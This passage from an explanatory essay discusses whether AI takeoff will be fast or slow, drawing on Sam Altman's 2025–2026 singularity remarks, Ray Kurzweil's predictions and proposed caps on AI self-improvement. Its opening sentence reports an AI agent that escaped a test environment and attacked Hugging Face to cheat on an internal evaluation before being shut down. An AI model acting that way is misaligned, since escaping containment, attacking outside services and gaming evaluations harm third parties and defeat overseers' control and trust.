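An AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. A few days later, in July 2026, Altman announced, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including that incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, also quotes a sceptic, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who noted that the AI was still trying to finish a task people had given it and that OpenAI was able to shut it down.

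Altman's view of what comes next resembles the timescale argument. In July he spoke of "one crazy exponential". He had made a similar point in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. According to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, the essay says exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is a single smooth curve. Fortune (2025) inferred from the essay's title that he expects a slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff.

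He is right about how exponentials look. From any point on the curve, the level is about a thousand times higher ten doublings ahead and a thousand times lower ten doublings back. But a smooth curve can still rise very fast. Calling progress exponential also assumes that D stays constant, which is disputed.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that by December Altman was saying only that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Nobody can time a takeoff whose start moves from July to some date after December. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave clearer dates in 2005, predicting human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Those 16 years would be a soft takeoff, although Kurzweil expected the singularity to be an unmistakable break with the past.

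Altman also admitted in December that it is hard to intuit what much smarter models could do, and how quickly. He proposes a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, which would lengthen D, and a limit on how much smarter than people it may become, which would hold down N until people caught up. He doesn't think the second limit has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too. Regulators would struggle to enforce either limit without an agreed way to measure an AI's intelligence.
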